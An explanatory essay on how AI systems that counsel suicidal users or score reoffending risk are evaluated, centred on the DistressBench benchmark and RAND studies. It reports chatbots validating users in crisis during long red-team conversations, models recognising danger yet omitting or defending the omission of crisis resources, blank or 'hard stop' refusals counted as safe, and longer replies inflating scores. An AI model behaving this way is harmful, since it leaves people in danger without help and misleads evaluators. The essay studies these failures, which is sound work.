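# How AI systems that counsel suicidal people or predict reoffending are judged morally

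## What it means to test whether a machine does a task rightly

Some AI systems now do work in which a mistake can lead to a death or years in prison. Chatbots reply to people who say they are thinking of ending their lives. Judges, prison officials and probation officers consult scores that estimate whether an offender will reoffend. Whether the systems do this work well is partly a technical question and partly a moral one. The moral part belongs to machine ethics, a field between computer science and philosophy that studies how machines should behave towards people and how to build machines that do so.

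Researchers in machine ethics have never settled how to tell whether a system has succeeded. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), a survey of 49 papers describing 48 systems, compares such systems with a thermostat. A good thermostat turns on the heating when the temperature drops below a set point, which anyone can check with a thermometer. A machine that counsels suicidal people, or rates an offender's risk of recidivism (offending again), has to do its task "in a moral fashion", and people disagree about what that means. They cannot settle the disagreement by looking more closely, as they could if they disagreed about whether a photograph shows a giraffe. Philosophers dispute whether objective moral facts exist at all, and those who believe in them concede that they are harder to establish than facts about giraffes.

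### Ways to evaluate a moral machine

Designers test such a machine by comparing what it does with a reference standard, meaning the answers or outcomes that count as right. Lay people or experts in ethics could supply the answers. Lay people's answers differ between cultures and, on questions such as euthanasia, within a single country. Even near-unanimity is weak evidence that an answer is right, since large parts of the world once accepted slavery. Experts in ethics also disagree on fundamentals, and some critics doubt that they have any special skill at moral judgement.

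Clinicians and criminologists are the obvious experts on suicide counselling and recidivism, and their expertise is easier to defend. But much of what they know is about what tends to happen, which isn't enough to decide how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid missing one emergency.

Law offers a way around these disputes where it exists, as it does for the conduct of war. But law doesn't cover most everyday morality. Lying, for example, is usually legal, yet people would be outraged by a machine that constantly deceived them.

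Other designers prefer to prove that the machine never departs from a written specification, either by logic or with a program that checks every state the machine can reach. This requires an existing specification that is correct and that others accept. It also suits machines made of explicit rules. A large language model, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, instead learns its behaviour from huge quantities of text, and nobody has written that behaviour down in a form that a proof could start from.

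An author who has no test or proof can offer a few worked examples or remark that the results look reasonable. Examples may show that an idea is workable, but they leave out every situation the author did not think of. Over half of the authors whom Tolmeijer and colleagues surveyed offered only examples or such remarks, or gave no evaluation at all. The rest divided about equally between tests and proofs. Nearly three in four proposals were for no particular domain. The others were for medicine, cars, home care, engineering or the military, and none were for criminal justice.

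That count describes research systems, many of them prototypes, with an ethical theory programmed into them. Researchers who study language models do run tests. In *Beyond Verdicts*, a survey published in 2026, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar reviewed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of these models and found that 75 per cent compared the models' verdicts with a reference standard. The tests are narrow, however. 96 per cent used fixed cases, and only 15 per cent checked whether a verdict fell within the range that reasonable people could accept. Three papers checked whether a model notices that it needs more information before it judges, a skill that a good counsellor needs.

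Tolmeijer and colleagues thought the practical damage was limited. They argued that extreme moral dilemmas are rare in ordinary life, and that in many domains lay people and experts agree on what decent behaviour is. Designers who confine their machines to "mundane contexts" need not wait for the philosophical puzzles about evaluation to be solved.

This claim fits a little oddly with the paper's own examples of moral tasks, which include counselling suicidal people and rating recidivism. Neither sounds mundane. But the claim has some merit even for these tasks. Hardly anybody thinks that a chatbot should encourage a suicidal person to die, or that an offender's score should depend on a clerk's mood. People disagree about how soon a chatbot should bring up a helpline, or how many people a state may hold who would have done no harm. So people may well agree on which answers are worst but disagree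 about the middling ones, and researchers can measure how much they disagree.

### The two tasks and the cost of errors

Suicidal ideation, the clinical term for thoughts of ending one's own life, ranges from a passing wish to a definite plan, and users may express any of it to a chatbot. Some chatbots are mental health products, while others are general assistants that a person first used for help with homework or a letter and later confided in. Both kinds respond in conversation, sometimes over weeks, with sympathy, questions, advice and perhaps a crisis referral, which directs the person to a helpline, an emergency service or other human help.

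A chatbot that misses signs that a user is suicidal, or agrees with a despairing user that nothing will improve, may contribute to a death. A chatbot can also do harm by overreacting. A person who mentions a dark thought in passing and is given a list of hotline numbers may feel dismissed and stop talking, and an unwanted visit from the police can make someone too frightened to raise the subject again. Either mistake harms the user most, but it also harms family and friends.

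A recidivism tool uses facts about a person, such as age and previous convictions, to compute a risk score, which is a number or category that estimates how likely that person is to offend again. Officials consult the score when they decide on bail, sentence, prison programmes or release. The person being scored seldom has a say in its use. If the score is too high, someone who would not have reoffended may lose months or years of freedom, and if it is too low, someone else may become the victim of a crime. The official who relied on the score suffers little from either error except blame, and is more likely to be blamed for releasing someone who reoffends than for holding someone who would not have. A violent crime by a released prisoner makes the news, but a prisoner held unnecessarily cannot show that he would have kept the law if released.

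The tasks also differ in what testers can check afterwards. Researchers can compare reoffending predictions with criminal records two years later, although these records omit undetected crimes, and rates differ depending on whether a study counts new arrests, new convictions or returns to prison. A chatbot's reply to a suicidal person has no comparable outcome to check. Most people who voice suicidal thoughts do not die by suicide, whatever the reply, and a death after a conversation does not by itself show that the conversation caused it. Testers therefore tend to grade the reply itself against someone's view of what a good reply is.

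Keeping machines away from both tasks would still raise a moral question, because a decision not to act also has a moral side, as Tolmeijer and colleagues observe of machines in general. A suicidal person without a chatbot may have nobody to talk to at three in the morning, and a judge would still have to guess whether a defendant will reoffend if there were no risk score.

The *Canada Protocol*, a checklist for AI in suicide prevention and mental health, is an early attempt to write a standard for a single domain. Mörch, Gupta and Mishara (2019) drew 329 recommendations from reports on AI ethics and guides to mental health technology, and discarded most as irrelevant or too technical. They put the rest to a Delphi consultation, in which experts comment anonymously over several rounds until they agree. Sixteen experts took part in the first round and eight in the second. The resulting checklist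 has 38 items in five groups: description of the system, privacy and transparency, security, health-related risks, and biases. A developer who fills it in has to explain what happens in a suicidal crisis, whether users know they are talking to a machine, who is legally accountable and how users can complain. The developer also has to estimate the system's detection errors and their consequences for users.

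So specialists could agree at least on what a developer should disclose, but the checklist sets no level of performance that a system must reach. A developer could correctly complete the item on errors by reporting that its system missed half of the people in danger. The designers wanted to guide people, not penalise them. When Mörch and colleagues asked the 16 experts on their panel whether AI developers would use the checklist, three answered yes and 13 could not say.

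### Counting errors

Applying a standard with levels requires numbers. In an invented example, a tool sorts 100 released prisoners into high and low risk, and researchers follow them for two years.

| | Reoffended | Did not reoffend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 30 | 12 | 42 |
| Low risk | 10 | 48 | 58 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of the group in which the predicted event occurs, here 40 per cent. The false positive rate is the share labelled high risk among people who do not reoffend, here 12 out of 60, or 20 per cent. The false negative rate is the share labelled low risk among people who do reoffend, here 10 out of 40, or 25 per cent. An official looking at a file marked "high risk" wants to know what share of the people with that label go on to reoffend. This is the positive predictive value, here 30 out of 42, or about 71 per cent.

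A tool that labels people high or low risk usually gives each person a finer score first, then labels those who score above a cut-off as high risk. Lowering the cut-off catches more of the people who will reoffend but also mislabels more of those who will not. Statistics can describe this trade-off but cannot determine the right cut-off, because that depends on how bad one kind of error is compared with the other.

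A tool's positive predictive value also depends on the base rate, the share of people in the group who reoffend. If only 20 people in a second group of 100 reoffend and both error rates stay the same, the tool labels 15 of the 20 high risk, along with 16 of the other 80. The positive predictive value drops to 15 out of 31, or 48 per cent, although the tool is no worse at recognising either kind of person. The dispute over COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in American courts, grew out of this kind of arithmetic.

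The drop is steeper when the event is rarer. If 20 users in 1,000 are in acute danger and a chatbot's detector has the same error rates, it flags 15 of them and 196 people who are not in danger, so about 7 per cent of its alarms are real. Validation, which means checking a tool's predictions against what happened, therefore has to take place in the population on which officials or companies use the tool.

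Calibration applies to scores expressed as probabilities. A score is calibrated if the people who receive it reoffend at that rate, whatever group they belong to. If a score of 30 per cent is calibrated, for example, 30 in 100 of the men who receive it reoffend, and so do 30 in 100 of the women. Calibration alone is of little use. If two groups have the same base rate of reoffending, a tool that gave everyone that rate as a score would be perfectly calibrated, but a judge could not use it to tell who is more likely to reoffend.

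The AUC ("area under the curve") measures that ability to rank. It is the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender scores higher than a randomly chosen non-reoffender, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect ranking. The tool in the table has an AUC of 0.775, including in the group with the lower base rate. A tool can therefore have a good AUC even if its probabilities are wrong or its cut-off is badly placed.

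For replies in a conversation, testers need people to do the marking, and then it matters whether the markers agree. Kappa is the usual measure of inter-rater agreement. It corrects for the agreement that chance would produce, by the formula

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose that two clinicians each judge the same 100 chatbot replies, that each accepts 80, and that they give the same mark to 84. Two people who each accepted 80 per cent at random would agree on 68 replies on average. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Researchers can use kappa to test the claim that experts converge. Where clinicians differ this much, a chatbot that departs from one clinician's answer may be no further from good practice than another clinician would be. Small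 differences between systems may therefore mean little on any benchmark that scores chatbots' replies against clinicians' answers.

A rubric is a written list of criteria, often weighted, that a marker uses to score a reply. It might award points for asking directly about suicidal thoughts and for naming a helpline, and deduct heavily for anything that could help the person come to harm. *MoReBench* (Handoko, Siegel and Lee, 2026), a benchmark for moral reasoning in general, relies on rubrics. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) object in *Position* that this kind of scoring can reward a model for listing considerations that play no part in its conclusion. They add that MoReBench's correction for long answers favours curt replies that meet the criteria without showing the reasoning. A rubric also cannot account for what its writers failed to foresee, and a model might earn every point in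 a crisis conversation while still sounding impersonal.

Because human marking is slow and expensive, many developers use an LLM judge, a language model that marks another model's replies against a rubric. It can mark thousands of conversations overnight. Its marks can be trusted only as far as they match those of qualified people on a shared sample. Testers can measure that match with kappa, but they also need to know how well those people agree with each other.

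### Right answers and right reasons

All these measures assess a system's outputs, and several researchers now argue that this is not enough for language models. In February 2026, Haas, Bridgers and Manzini, with colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities, published a roadmap in *Nature* for testing what they call moral competence. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news service of a co-author's university, the roadmap distinguishes moral performance, which means producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which means producing them because of the considerations that make them appropriate.

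Text that looks like moral reasoning may come from memorised examples or statistical shortcuts, which the roadmap calls the facsimile problem. Okdiario's *El gran problema no es que la IA mienta* compares this to a pupil who performs well by copying a neighbour's exam paper without knowing the subject. Fluent prose makes such text easy to mistake for moral reasoning, an effect that Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) compare to seeing faces in clouds in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*.

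Haas and colleagues propose harder tests. Testers should write cases that are unlikely to be in a model's training data, such as a father who donates sperm so that his son can have a child, which superficially resembles incest but raises different moral issues. They should repeat each case in different wordings and formats, because models have given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple choice. They should also change one detail at a time, including details that ought to make no difference. For example, a chatbot's reply to a suicidal user should depend on the user's age but not on their spelling. Better test cases can't remove the difficulty that moral standards vary between cultures and professions, so Haas and colleagues also suggest evaluations specific to each culture.

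How much competence matters depends on the task. The roadmap argues that competence is probably the best evidence that a model will keep performing well at scale. This argument is strong for a chatbot, since no test set can anticipate everything a distressed person might type. It is weaker for predicting reoffending, because many risk scores simply add up points and cannot respond to reasons, and researchers can check their predictions against what happened. For these scores, the reasons that need scrutiny are those of the people who chose the factors and the cut-off.

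An experiment by Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), reported in *Discerning What Matters*, supports the worry about chatbots. They took 12 moral scenarios from published datasets, collected answers from six language models and from lay people, and had 590 assessors choose the better answer in a series of pairs. No model did significantly worse than the lay respondents on any of five skills, which included spotting the relevant facts and noticing what information was missing. The researchers then wrote 12 new scenarios that mixed relevant facts with irrelevant ones, and this time several models did significantly worse than people at picking out the relevant facts. Developers have since replaced these models, so we can infer little about how today's would score. But the experiment does show that leaving irrelevant facts out of a scenario makes the task easier for a model. When a person in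 crisis talks to a chatbot, the sign of danger may be one sentence about finding a new home for the dog, halfway through a conversation about rent.

Kierans and colleagues argue that most existing tests address a "moral value problem", which is to predict *P*(*j* | *q*, π), the spread of judgements *j* that a population π would give on a moral question *q*. Few address the "moral norm problem", in which a model must take a question and a moral theory and produce a judgement, with a justification that validly derives it from the theory's principles and the relevant facts. A model can succeed at either and fail at the other. For instance, a model that scores high on caring about harm might choose the option with the smallest total harm, as a utilitarian would, or refuse to use one person as a mere means whatever the total, as a follower of Kant would. Kierans and colleagues could not find a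 benchmark with everything they think a test of norms requires, including a shared vocabulary of norms and a check on whether models recognise the relevant features of a case.

Their formula needs a moral theory to derive the correct answer from, but people dispute which theory to use, so Snoswell and colleagues doubt that moral questions have a single correct answer to score against. In suicide counselling and criminal justice, the working norms come less from moral theory than from clinical guidance, professional codes and statutes. Even there, agreement on values doesn't settle what a system should do. Nearly everyone who designs a crisis chatbot values both the user's life and the user's privacy, but the chatbot still needs a rule for when a user describes a plan and begs it to tell no one. A test of whether the model gives weight to life and privacy would not show which rule it follows.

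## Chatbot replies scored against clinicians' answers

Researchers can test a chatbot against clinicians' judgment if clinicians know better than most people what a suicidal person needs to hear. The clinicians' task varies between studies. In two studies from RAND, an American nonprofit research organisation, clinicians rated possible replies, or rated how dangerous it would be to answer a question. Clinicians wrote what a good reply to a particular person should contain for DistressBench, a benchmark from Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers.

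### The RAND studies

Both RAND studies appeared in 2025 and tested models that their developers have since replaced. *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2025) used the Suicide Intervention Response Inventory (SIRI-2), a training exercise for mental health professionals. It contains 24 remarks by imaginary patients, each followed by two replies that a clinician might give. The test-taker rates each reply from −3 (highly inappropriate) to +3 (highly appropriate). The score is the sum of the differences between these ratings and those of a panel of suicide experts, so a lower score is better.

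Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 36.7, ChatGPT-4o 45.7 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 54.5. Lower scores are better, and the best possible score was 12.9. In earlier studies, counsellors with a master's degree scored 54.7 before a course in suicide intervention and 41.0 after it. Experienced volunteers on a Belgian crisis line scored 47.5, and Italian psychiatrists scored 55.7.

However, all three models were too lenient, on average rating replies 0.6 to 0.9 points more appropriate than the experts did. Claude's ratings correlated at 0.96 with the experts' but were still too high, so a model can put replies in nearly the right order and still approve of some that experts would reject. That should worry anyone who uses a language model to grade other models' replies. McBain and colleagues concede that "serving as referee is not the same as active engagement," so the ratings are weaker evidence of how the same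 model would talk to a suicidal person.

McBain's team tested chatbots' own answers in a study published in *Psychiatric Services* in August 2025. Petrova (2025) reports in *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds* that the researchers wrote 30 questions about suicide, ranging from requests for statistics to requests for instructions. Thirteen clinicians rated the risk that someone could use a direct answer to harm themselves, and the researchers sorted the questions into five levels by average rating. They then asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each question 100 times and recorded which of the 9,000 replies were direct answers. According to 404 Media, they ran these tests in October 2024.

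| Direct answers | Very low risk | High risk | Very high risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 100% | 78% | 0% |
| Claude | 100% | 69% | 0% |
| Gemini | 25% | 20% | 0% |

ChatGPT and Claude responded as the clinicians' ratings implied they should to questions at the lowest and highest risk levels, but the ratings made little difference in between. Psychiatric News' *Chatbots Offer Inconsistent Answers to Suicide-Related Queries* (2025) reports that ChatGPT answered 78 per cent of high-risk questions directly, compared with 73 per cent of low-risk ones. According to HealthDay, the odds of a direct answer at low, medium or high risk were not statistically different from the odds at very low risk.

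With only thirty questions spread over five levels, the study could easily have missed a modest difference between levels. Asking each question 100 times shows how consistently a chatbot treats it but doesn't add any new questions. The thirteen clinicians were also a small convenience sample, and a different group might have sorted the questions differently. Still, the finding is consistent with a review of four studies, *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, which found that chatbots agreed adequately with clinicians at the extremes of risk but failed in the middle. In one of those studies, GPT-4o recommended hospital for every veteran whose case it assessed, however acute the case was.

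Newer chatbots are better at identifying suicide risk, according to research covered in Axios' *Study* (2026), so the RAND percentages are not a reliable guide to how a chatbot would respond to a user today.

### Why refusal is a poor measure of safety

The 30-question study counted direct answers, which is the right measure for requests for instructions. A chatbot that refuses such a request has done at least one thing correctly, and hardly any clinician would disagree.

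For other questions, counting every refusal as safe can mislead, because it makes a chatbot that withholds help look cautious. Petrova reports that ChatGPT often gave no direct answer when asked for online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts, and that when it referred users to a helpline, it gave an outdated number. A single word in the question, rather than the risk behind it, may also have triggered some refusals.

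Many people in crisis say that they are tired of being a burden or can't see the point of next year, without asking for anything that a chatbot could refuse. McBain and colleagues describe the usual safeguard in such cases as a "hard stop", in which the chatbot refers the person to a helpline and ends the exchange. They think the referral may help but that stopping there can waste an opportunity. *Between Help and Harm* (2025) rated three models' replies to 2,046 messages using a protocol designed by psychologists. It found that the models relied on formulaic default replies and handled indirect signs of risk poorly.

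*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the models tested, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, returned an empty reply in 7.5 per cent of attempts. This figure is an upper bound, because one empty reply tended to lead to another. A test that counted refusals as safe would have passed all of these replies. The rate was 34.2 per cent in conversations where the user grew more and more agitated, but only 0.8 per cent in those about planning suicide. A filter between the model and the researchers was apparently reacting to hostile language more than to danger. The researchers could not tell whether the filter belonged to Anthropic or to the service they used to reach the model.

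Blank replies also distorted a comparison between versions. Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher than Fable 5 overall, 71.6 per cent against 69.4, because it replied more often. On the conversations that both answered, it scored lower, 72.6 per cent against 74.9.

Refusal tests are worth keeping as a minimum requirement because they catch the worst thing a chatbot can do, take little effort to run, and cover a matter on which people agree. But most leading models now meet that requirement most of the time. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes tests by the Seattle company Mpathic in which six major models mostly avoided dangerous answers to prompts about suicide but had trouble when the risk was subtle or emerged over a long conversation. A refusal test can't show which models handle those conversations well.

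### Who wrote the DistressBench standard

DistressBench, published in October 2026, consists of 718 invented conversations in English. Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's messages, with the faulty grammar and changes of mood they would expect from someone in distress. The conversations fall into 23 types, including suicidal ideation, the aftermath of an attempt, psychosis, grief and loneliness. The user sends a single message in 299 conversations and several, nearly always three, in the other 419.

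Each conversation has its own rubric of 6 to 20 criteria, and the rubrics contain 6,901 criteria in all. A marker can judge each criterion as met or not met. Each also has a weight from 1 to 20, which shows how much it matters compared with the others in the same rubric.

The clinician supplied the user's messages and some clinical notes, Google's language model Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite drafted a rubric from them, and the clinician revised it. The model then used the revised rubric to draft an ideal reply, which the clinician also revised. Because the model wrote the first drafts, busy clinicians may have approved whatever it proposed.

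Rein and colleagues could check how much clinicians had changed Gemini's draft rubrics, because the drafts survive for 659 conversations. Gemini had written seven criteria for each conversation, 4,613 in total, and ranked them from 1 to 7. Clinicians left 531 of these unchanged, reworded the other 88.5 per cent, and added 1,731 more. They also discarded Gemini's weights. This is good evidence that they didn't simply approve the drafts, although the reworded criteria include any with only one word changed.

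The drafts did shape the structure of the rubrics. The researchers and practising clinicians had chosen seven dimensions of crisis support, and Gemini was instructed to write one criterion for each. Clinicians could delete a criterion that didn't suit the conversation, but they kept most of the criteria. As a result, 669 of the 718 rubrics give the chatbot credit for saying it is not a clinician, which clinicians might not have thought of if they had written the rubrics from scratch.

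### How a reply earns its score

Three language models act as judges: Claude Opus 4.8, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each decides whether the reply meets each criterion, and the majority prevails. If criterion *i* has weight *w*ᵢ, and ℓᵢ is 1 when the majority finds it met and 0 otherwise, the score for the conversation is

S = Σ *w*ᵢℓᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ,

which is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. A model goes through each conversation three times, and its overall score is the average over all runs and all 718 conversations.

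In an invented example, a woman writes that since losing her job she has begun to think her children would be better off without her. Two replies to her might be scored as follows.

| Criterion | Weight | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises that she may be thinking of suicide | 14 | Met | Met |
| Suggests something she can do now to ease her distress | 12 | Not met | Met |
| Tells her how to reach 988, the US crisis line | 18 | Met | Met |
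| States that the chatbot is not a clinician | 4 | Not met | Met |
| Contains no harmful suggestion | 12 | Met | Not met |

Reply A scores 44 of the 60 available points (14 + 18 + 12), or 73 per cent. Reply B scores 48, or 80 per cent.

Reply B scores higher even though it contains a harmful suggestion, because the formula lets good features make up for bad ones. Few people would accept that trade-off in a real crisis. The problem is rare among the models tested because most of their replies contain nothing harmful, but a developer who relied on the total score alone might overlook the few that do. A pass-or-fail test for harmful content before the weighted scoring would prevent this.

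In the longer conversations, the judges read the whole exchange but mark only the last reply, because Rein and colleagues reason that this is the one the user is left with. A chatbot that gives a helpline number in its first reply but doesn't repeat it in its third therefore loses the points. If the judges had credited criteria met in any reply, the verdict on about one criterion in seven would have changed.

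### What the models did and left out

The best of the 25 models, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, earned 88.4 per cent of the weighted points. The median model earned 71.4 per cent and the weakest, Meta's older Llama 4 Maverick, 41.2 per cent. Muse Spark 1.2 met every criterion in only 40.4 per cent of conversations, and the median model in only 2.3 per cent. Many of the models in the middle scored too close together to rank.

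The clinicians' ideal replies scored 98.7 per cent, which shows that a reply can meet the criteria. Their ten-point lead over the best model is not a reliable measure of how clinicians compare with models, because the clinicians could see the rubric as they wrote and the models could not. A fair human baseline would need clinicians to reply to the same messages without seeing the rubric, and they might well score far below 98.7 per cent.

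The totals conceal large differences between the seven dimensions.

| Dimension | What earns credit | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimers | Saying that the chatbot is not a clinician or a substitute for one | 8.3% | 84.6% |
| De-escalation | Offering practical steps to reduce distress | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Actionable resources | Giving correct crisis services for the user's location | 70.3% | 86.6% |
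| Identification | Recognising the distress and its type | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Compassionate engagement | Showing empathy without flattery | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Harmless response | Suggesting nothing dangerous or illegal | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Moralisation | Avoiding shaming or condescension | 98.2% | 99.2% |

Models did best at avoiding what a reply should leave out and worst at including what it needs. A typical reply was kind and harmless but gave the person little to do next. Rein and colleagues point out that at least one model already on the market does much better on each of the weak dimensions, so the limits of the technology can't explain the others' low scores.

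Scores hardly changed with the user's situation, averaging 70.0 per cent when the user was planning to act and 71.9 per cent when the user was already acting. Rein and colleagues regret that models do not improve as the danger grows. But the scores can also be read more favourably, because urgent conversations have rubrics written for that urgency, so a model has to change its reply to keep the same score.

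Conversations with several user messages scored lower than single exchanges, 68.5 per cent against 74.2. Models may get worse as a conversation goes on, but the longer conversations may also be harder or have more demanding rubrics. Marking only the last reply may also lower the scores. To investigate, the researchers had clinicians rate the safety of each reply along the way. The clinicians' ratings agreed hardly better than chance, with a kappa of about 0.03, and the researchers withdrew the analysis.

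Three messages are also a short conversation for someone who confides in a chatbot every night, so Scale AI added 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each, in which trained testers tried to get Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to respond badly. They succeeded in 18. The most common fault, found in 15, was agreeing with and validating a user in crisis when the situation called for intervention. The testers were deliberately trying to cause failures in one small model, so their success rate is weak evidence about ordinary users or other models.

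### Recognised crises with help missing

The result that Rein and colleagues stress most concerns what happens after a model has noticed the danger. They count a crisis as recognised when the final reply meets every identification criterion in the rubric. They then ask how often that reply misses at least one criterion for actionable resources:

G = P(at least one resource criterion missed | all identification criteria met).

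A recognition-action gap occurs when a model recognises a crisis but its reply lacks a resource action that the clinician had requested. This happened in 12,824 of the 36,337 crises recognised across all the models, or 35.3 per cent. The rate ranged from 15.9 per cent for the strongest model to 69.6 per cent for the weakest.

Even in these conversations, the model usually directed people in recognised danger to human help. Rein and colleagues examined a random sample of 200 and found that in 94.5 per cent, the model had at some point encouraged the user to contact a crisis line, an emergency service, a professional or a trusted person. In 82 per cent it did so in the final reply, and in 77 per cent it named a crisis line or emergency service at some point.

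Multiplying that 5.5 per cent by the 35.3 per cent gives about 2 in every 100 recognised crises in which the model did not refer the user to anyone. Including conversations in which the help offered was inadequate to the danger raises the figure to about 3 in 100. These are rough estimates, because a language model first coded the sample of 200 and one of the researchers checked 20. Both figures are much less alarming than 35.3 per cent, but they are not negligible for services with hundreds of millions of users.

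Most of the gap consists of vague or incomplete advice, and how much that matters depends on the person. A suggestion to ring a friend may help someone who is lonely and low. Someone who has made a suicide plan needs a number to call now or another person in the room, and a friendly remark about seeking support is a poor substitute. The clinicians wrote their resource criteria with such differences in mind, but these are lost in a single percentage.

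The gap is probably real. In a sample of 300 conversations, it was 38.0 per cent when clinicians marked the replies and 38.6 per cent when language models did. Short replies don't explain it either, since the gap was nearly as large among the longest quarter of replies as among the shortest. VERA-MH, a benchmark that uses simulated users instead of fixed messages, showed the same pattern of good detection and poor guidance towards human care.

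### Whether clinicians agree on the standard

To check the judges, three clinicians independently marked replies to 75 of the conversations, which required 2,908 decisions about whether a reply met a criterion. The clinicians were unanimous on three quarters of these decisions. Their kappa was 0.640, well above chance but some way short of full agreement.

The panel of language models agreed with individual clinicians more closely than the clinicians agreed with each other, with an average kappa of 0.732. The panel's verdict is the majority of three models' judgments, so one model's mistake is usually outvoted, while each clinician's mistakes count in full. Rein and colleagues therefore say that the higher agreement does not make the panel a better clinician. They had also picked the panel as the best of 455 combinations on these same conversations, but testing the choice on conversations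 left out of the selection lowered the average kappa only to 0.726.

Llama 4 Maverick is an odd choice for the panel of three judges. When tested as a chatbot, it met just 20.2 per cent of the identification criteria. In a separate exercise, it distinguished the clinician's reply from a deliberately bad one only 66 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing, and the researchers excluded it from that analysis. It is also the most lenient of the three judges. Its maker, Meta, has the three highest-scoring models on the benchmark and bought 49 per cent of Scale AI in 2025.

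The researchers' checks resolve most of this worry. Removing the Meta judge did not lower the scores of Meta's models any more than those of models from unrelated companies. A completely different panel produced almost the same ranking, with the same top five in the same order, but it gave every model a lower score, with a median of 66.6 per cent instead of 71.4. Readers can therefore trust the order of the models more than the percentages.

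Agreement between clinicians varied by dimension, but kappa is a misleading guide to where they differed. On disclaimers, they gave the same verdict 92.8 per cent of the time, yet kappa was only 0.274. About 5 per cent of replies met these criteria, so two people marking at random at that rate would agree about 90 per cent of the time, and kappa measures only agreement beyond that level.

Clinicians' raw agreement was lowest on identification, which is whether the chatbot recognised a crisis, at 75.1 per cent. Subtle cases were not the cause, since clinicians agreed slightly less often when the user's distress was explicit than when it was hidden. They disagreed because the instructions did not say whether a reply had to name the danger or could show recognition of it by responding appropriately. A reply that says "please call 988 tonight" without mentioning suicide could therefore pass or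 fail. Rein and colleagues intend to fix this first in a revision. The ambiguity also affects the recognition-action gap, because identification decides which conversations enter the calculation, but the gap stayed between 37.5 and 39.6 per cent when calculated from each clinician's verdicts alone.

All these figures measure whether a reply meets a criterion that someone has already written. They don't measure whether a second clinician would have written the same criterion or given it the same weight. The weights matter little, since giving every criterion equal weight barely changes the ranking. The choice of criteria is harder to test, because two clinicians would have to write separate rubrics for the same conversation, and the replies would have to be scored against both.

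A more practical difficulty is that longer replies scored higher within a conversation, with a correlation of 0.43. Muse Spark 1.2 wrote a median of 747 words, compared with 320 across all the models. When the researchers adjusted for length, Muse Spark fell from first place to seventh and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra took the lead. They reasonably argue that the adjustment probably goes too far, because a helpline number and a safety plan take up space, so removing the effect of length also removes some of the credit for help. But none of the scoring dimensions rewards brevity, and 747 words is more than many people could take in during a crisis.

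The most serious doubt is whether a high score means a good reply. When the clinicians marked their sample, they also said whether they would send each final reply to the user. Replies that a clinician would send met 66.5 per cent of the criteria by that clinician's own marking, and those they would not send met 58.2 per cent. When one reply of each sort was compared, the one the clinician would send met a higher share of the criteria 63 per cent of the time. That is a weak link, even though the same person made both judgements. The clinicians also disagreed with each other about which replies to send, with a kappa of about 0.05.

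These experts agreed fairly well on the parts of a reply but hardly at all on whether to send it. Perhaps the question was too loosely worded, or clinicians differ on what is good enough. Rein and colleagues advise reading the score as the share of criteria met, not as a measure of care delivered. They plan a study in which clinicians judge whole replies of similar length. Until someone does that study, a worried parent can learn very little from a five-point difference between two chatbots.

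### When the models' choices differ from the clinicians'

A model might leave something out of a reply because it can't detect the omission, or because its training has favoured a different sort of reply. To separate these explanations, Rein and colleagues showed each of 22 models one of its own replies that had failed a criterion, next to a clinician's reply that had met it. They asked which was the better message to send. Separately, they quoted the criterion and asked which reply satisfied it.

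With Llama 4 Maverick excluded, inability explained only 4 per cent of the lost points. For 85 per cent, the model identified the reply that met the criterion but did not choose it as the better message. Where the missing item was a resource, the models defended leaving it out in 39 per cent of their written justifications.

Style may explain part of this. Models chose a reply that met the criterion 34 per cent of the time when another model had written it, but only 10 per cent of the time when the clinician had. The test also compares finished replies, so it cannot show why the original reply left something out.

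Rein and colleagues decline to say which side is right, calling it a clinical question. The clinicians have a much stronger case on helplines for people in immediate danger, since an unnecessary referral may briefly irritate the user but a missing one may lead to a death. In less urgent cases the models' choices are worth considering, because clinicians themselves disagree about which replies they would send.

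### Whether a missing disclaimer is a moral failing

The models did worst on disclaimers, with 22 of the 25 meeting between 5.4 and 10.9 per cent of the criteria for them. Anyone who treats a low score on crisis support as a moral failing would have to fault almost the whole industry for not writing "I am not a therapist".

That view has some merit. A lonely person who has confided in a chatbot for months may come to rely on it as they would on a clinician and put off seeing a real one. It would also be dishonest for a chatbot to let people believe it has qualifications or duties it lacks. The *Canada Protocol* includes a question about whether users know they are talking to a machine, which reflects a similar concern.

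DistressBench checks only whether the last reply in a short conversation says that the chatbot is not a therapist. A company could instead display that statement permanently, or have the chatbot say it at the start and repeat it whenever a user seems confused. Someone who has just admitted to wanting to die may also hear "I am not a therapist" as a polite way of ending the conversation. Omitting the statement becomes a failing when the user has mistaken the chatbot for a clinician, or when the chatbot has encouraged the mistake. Failing to give someone with a suicide plan a number to call is much more plainly wrong, and it would be a pity if one total score made the two omissions look alike.

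Rein and colleagues concede much of this. They say that disclaimers appear throughout the benchmark because of their instructions to the drafting model, and that this is not a clinical finding. Clinicians usually kept these criteria but reduced their weight more than any others', to about 5 per cent of the total. Rein and colleagues also argue that one model's score of 84.6 per cent shows that the criteria can be met, so leaving disclaimers out of other models' replies is a product design decision. Removing the disclaimer criteria altogether raises the models' scores by 0.2 to 3.9 percentage points and does not change their ranking.

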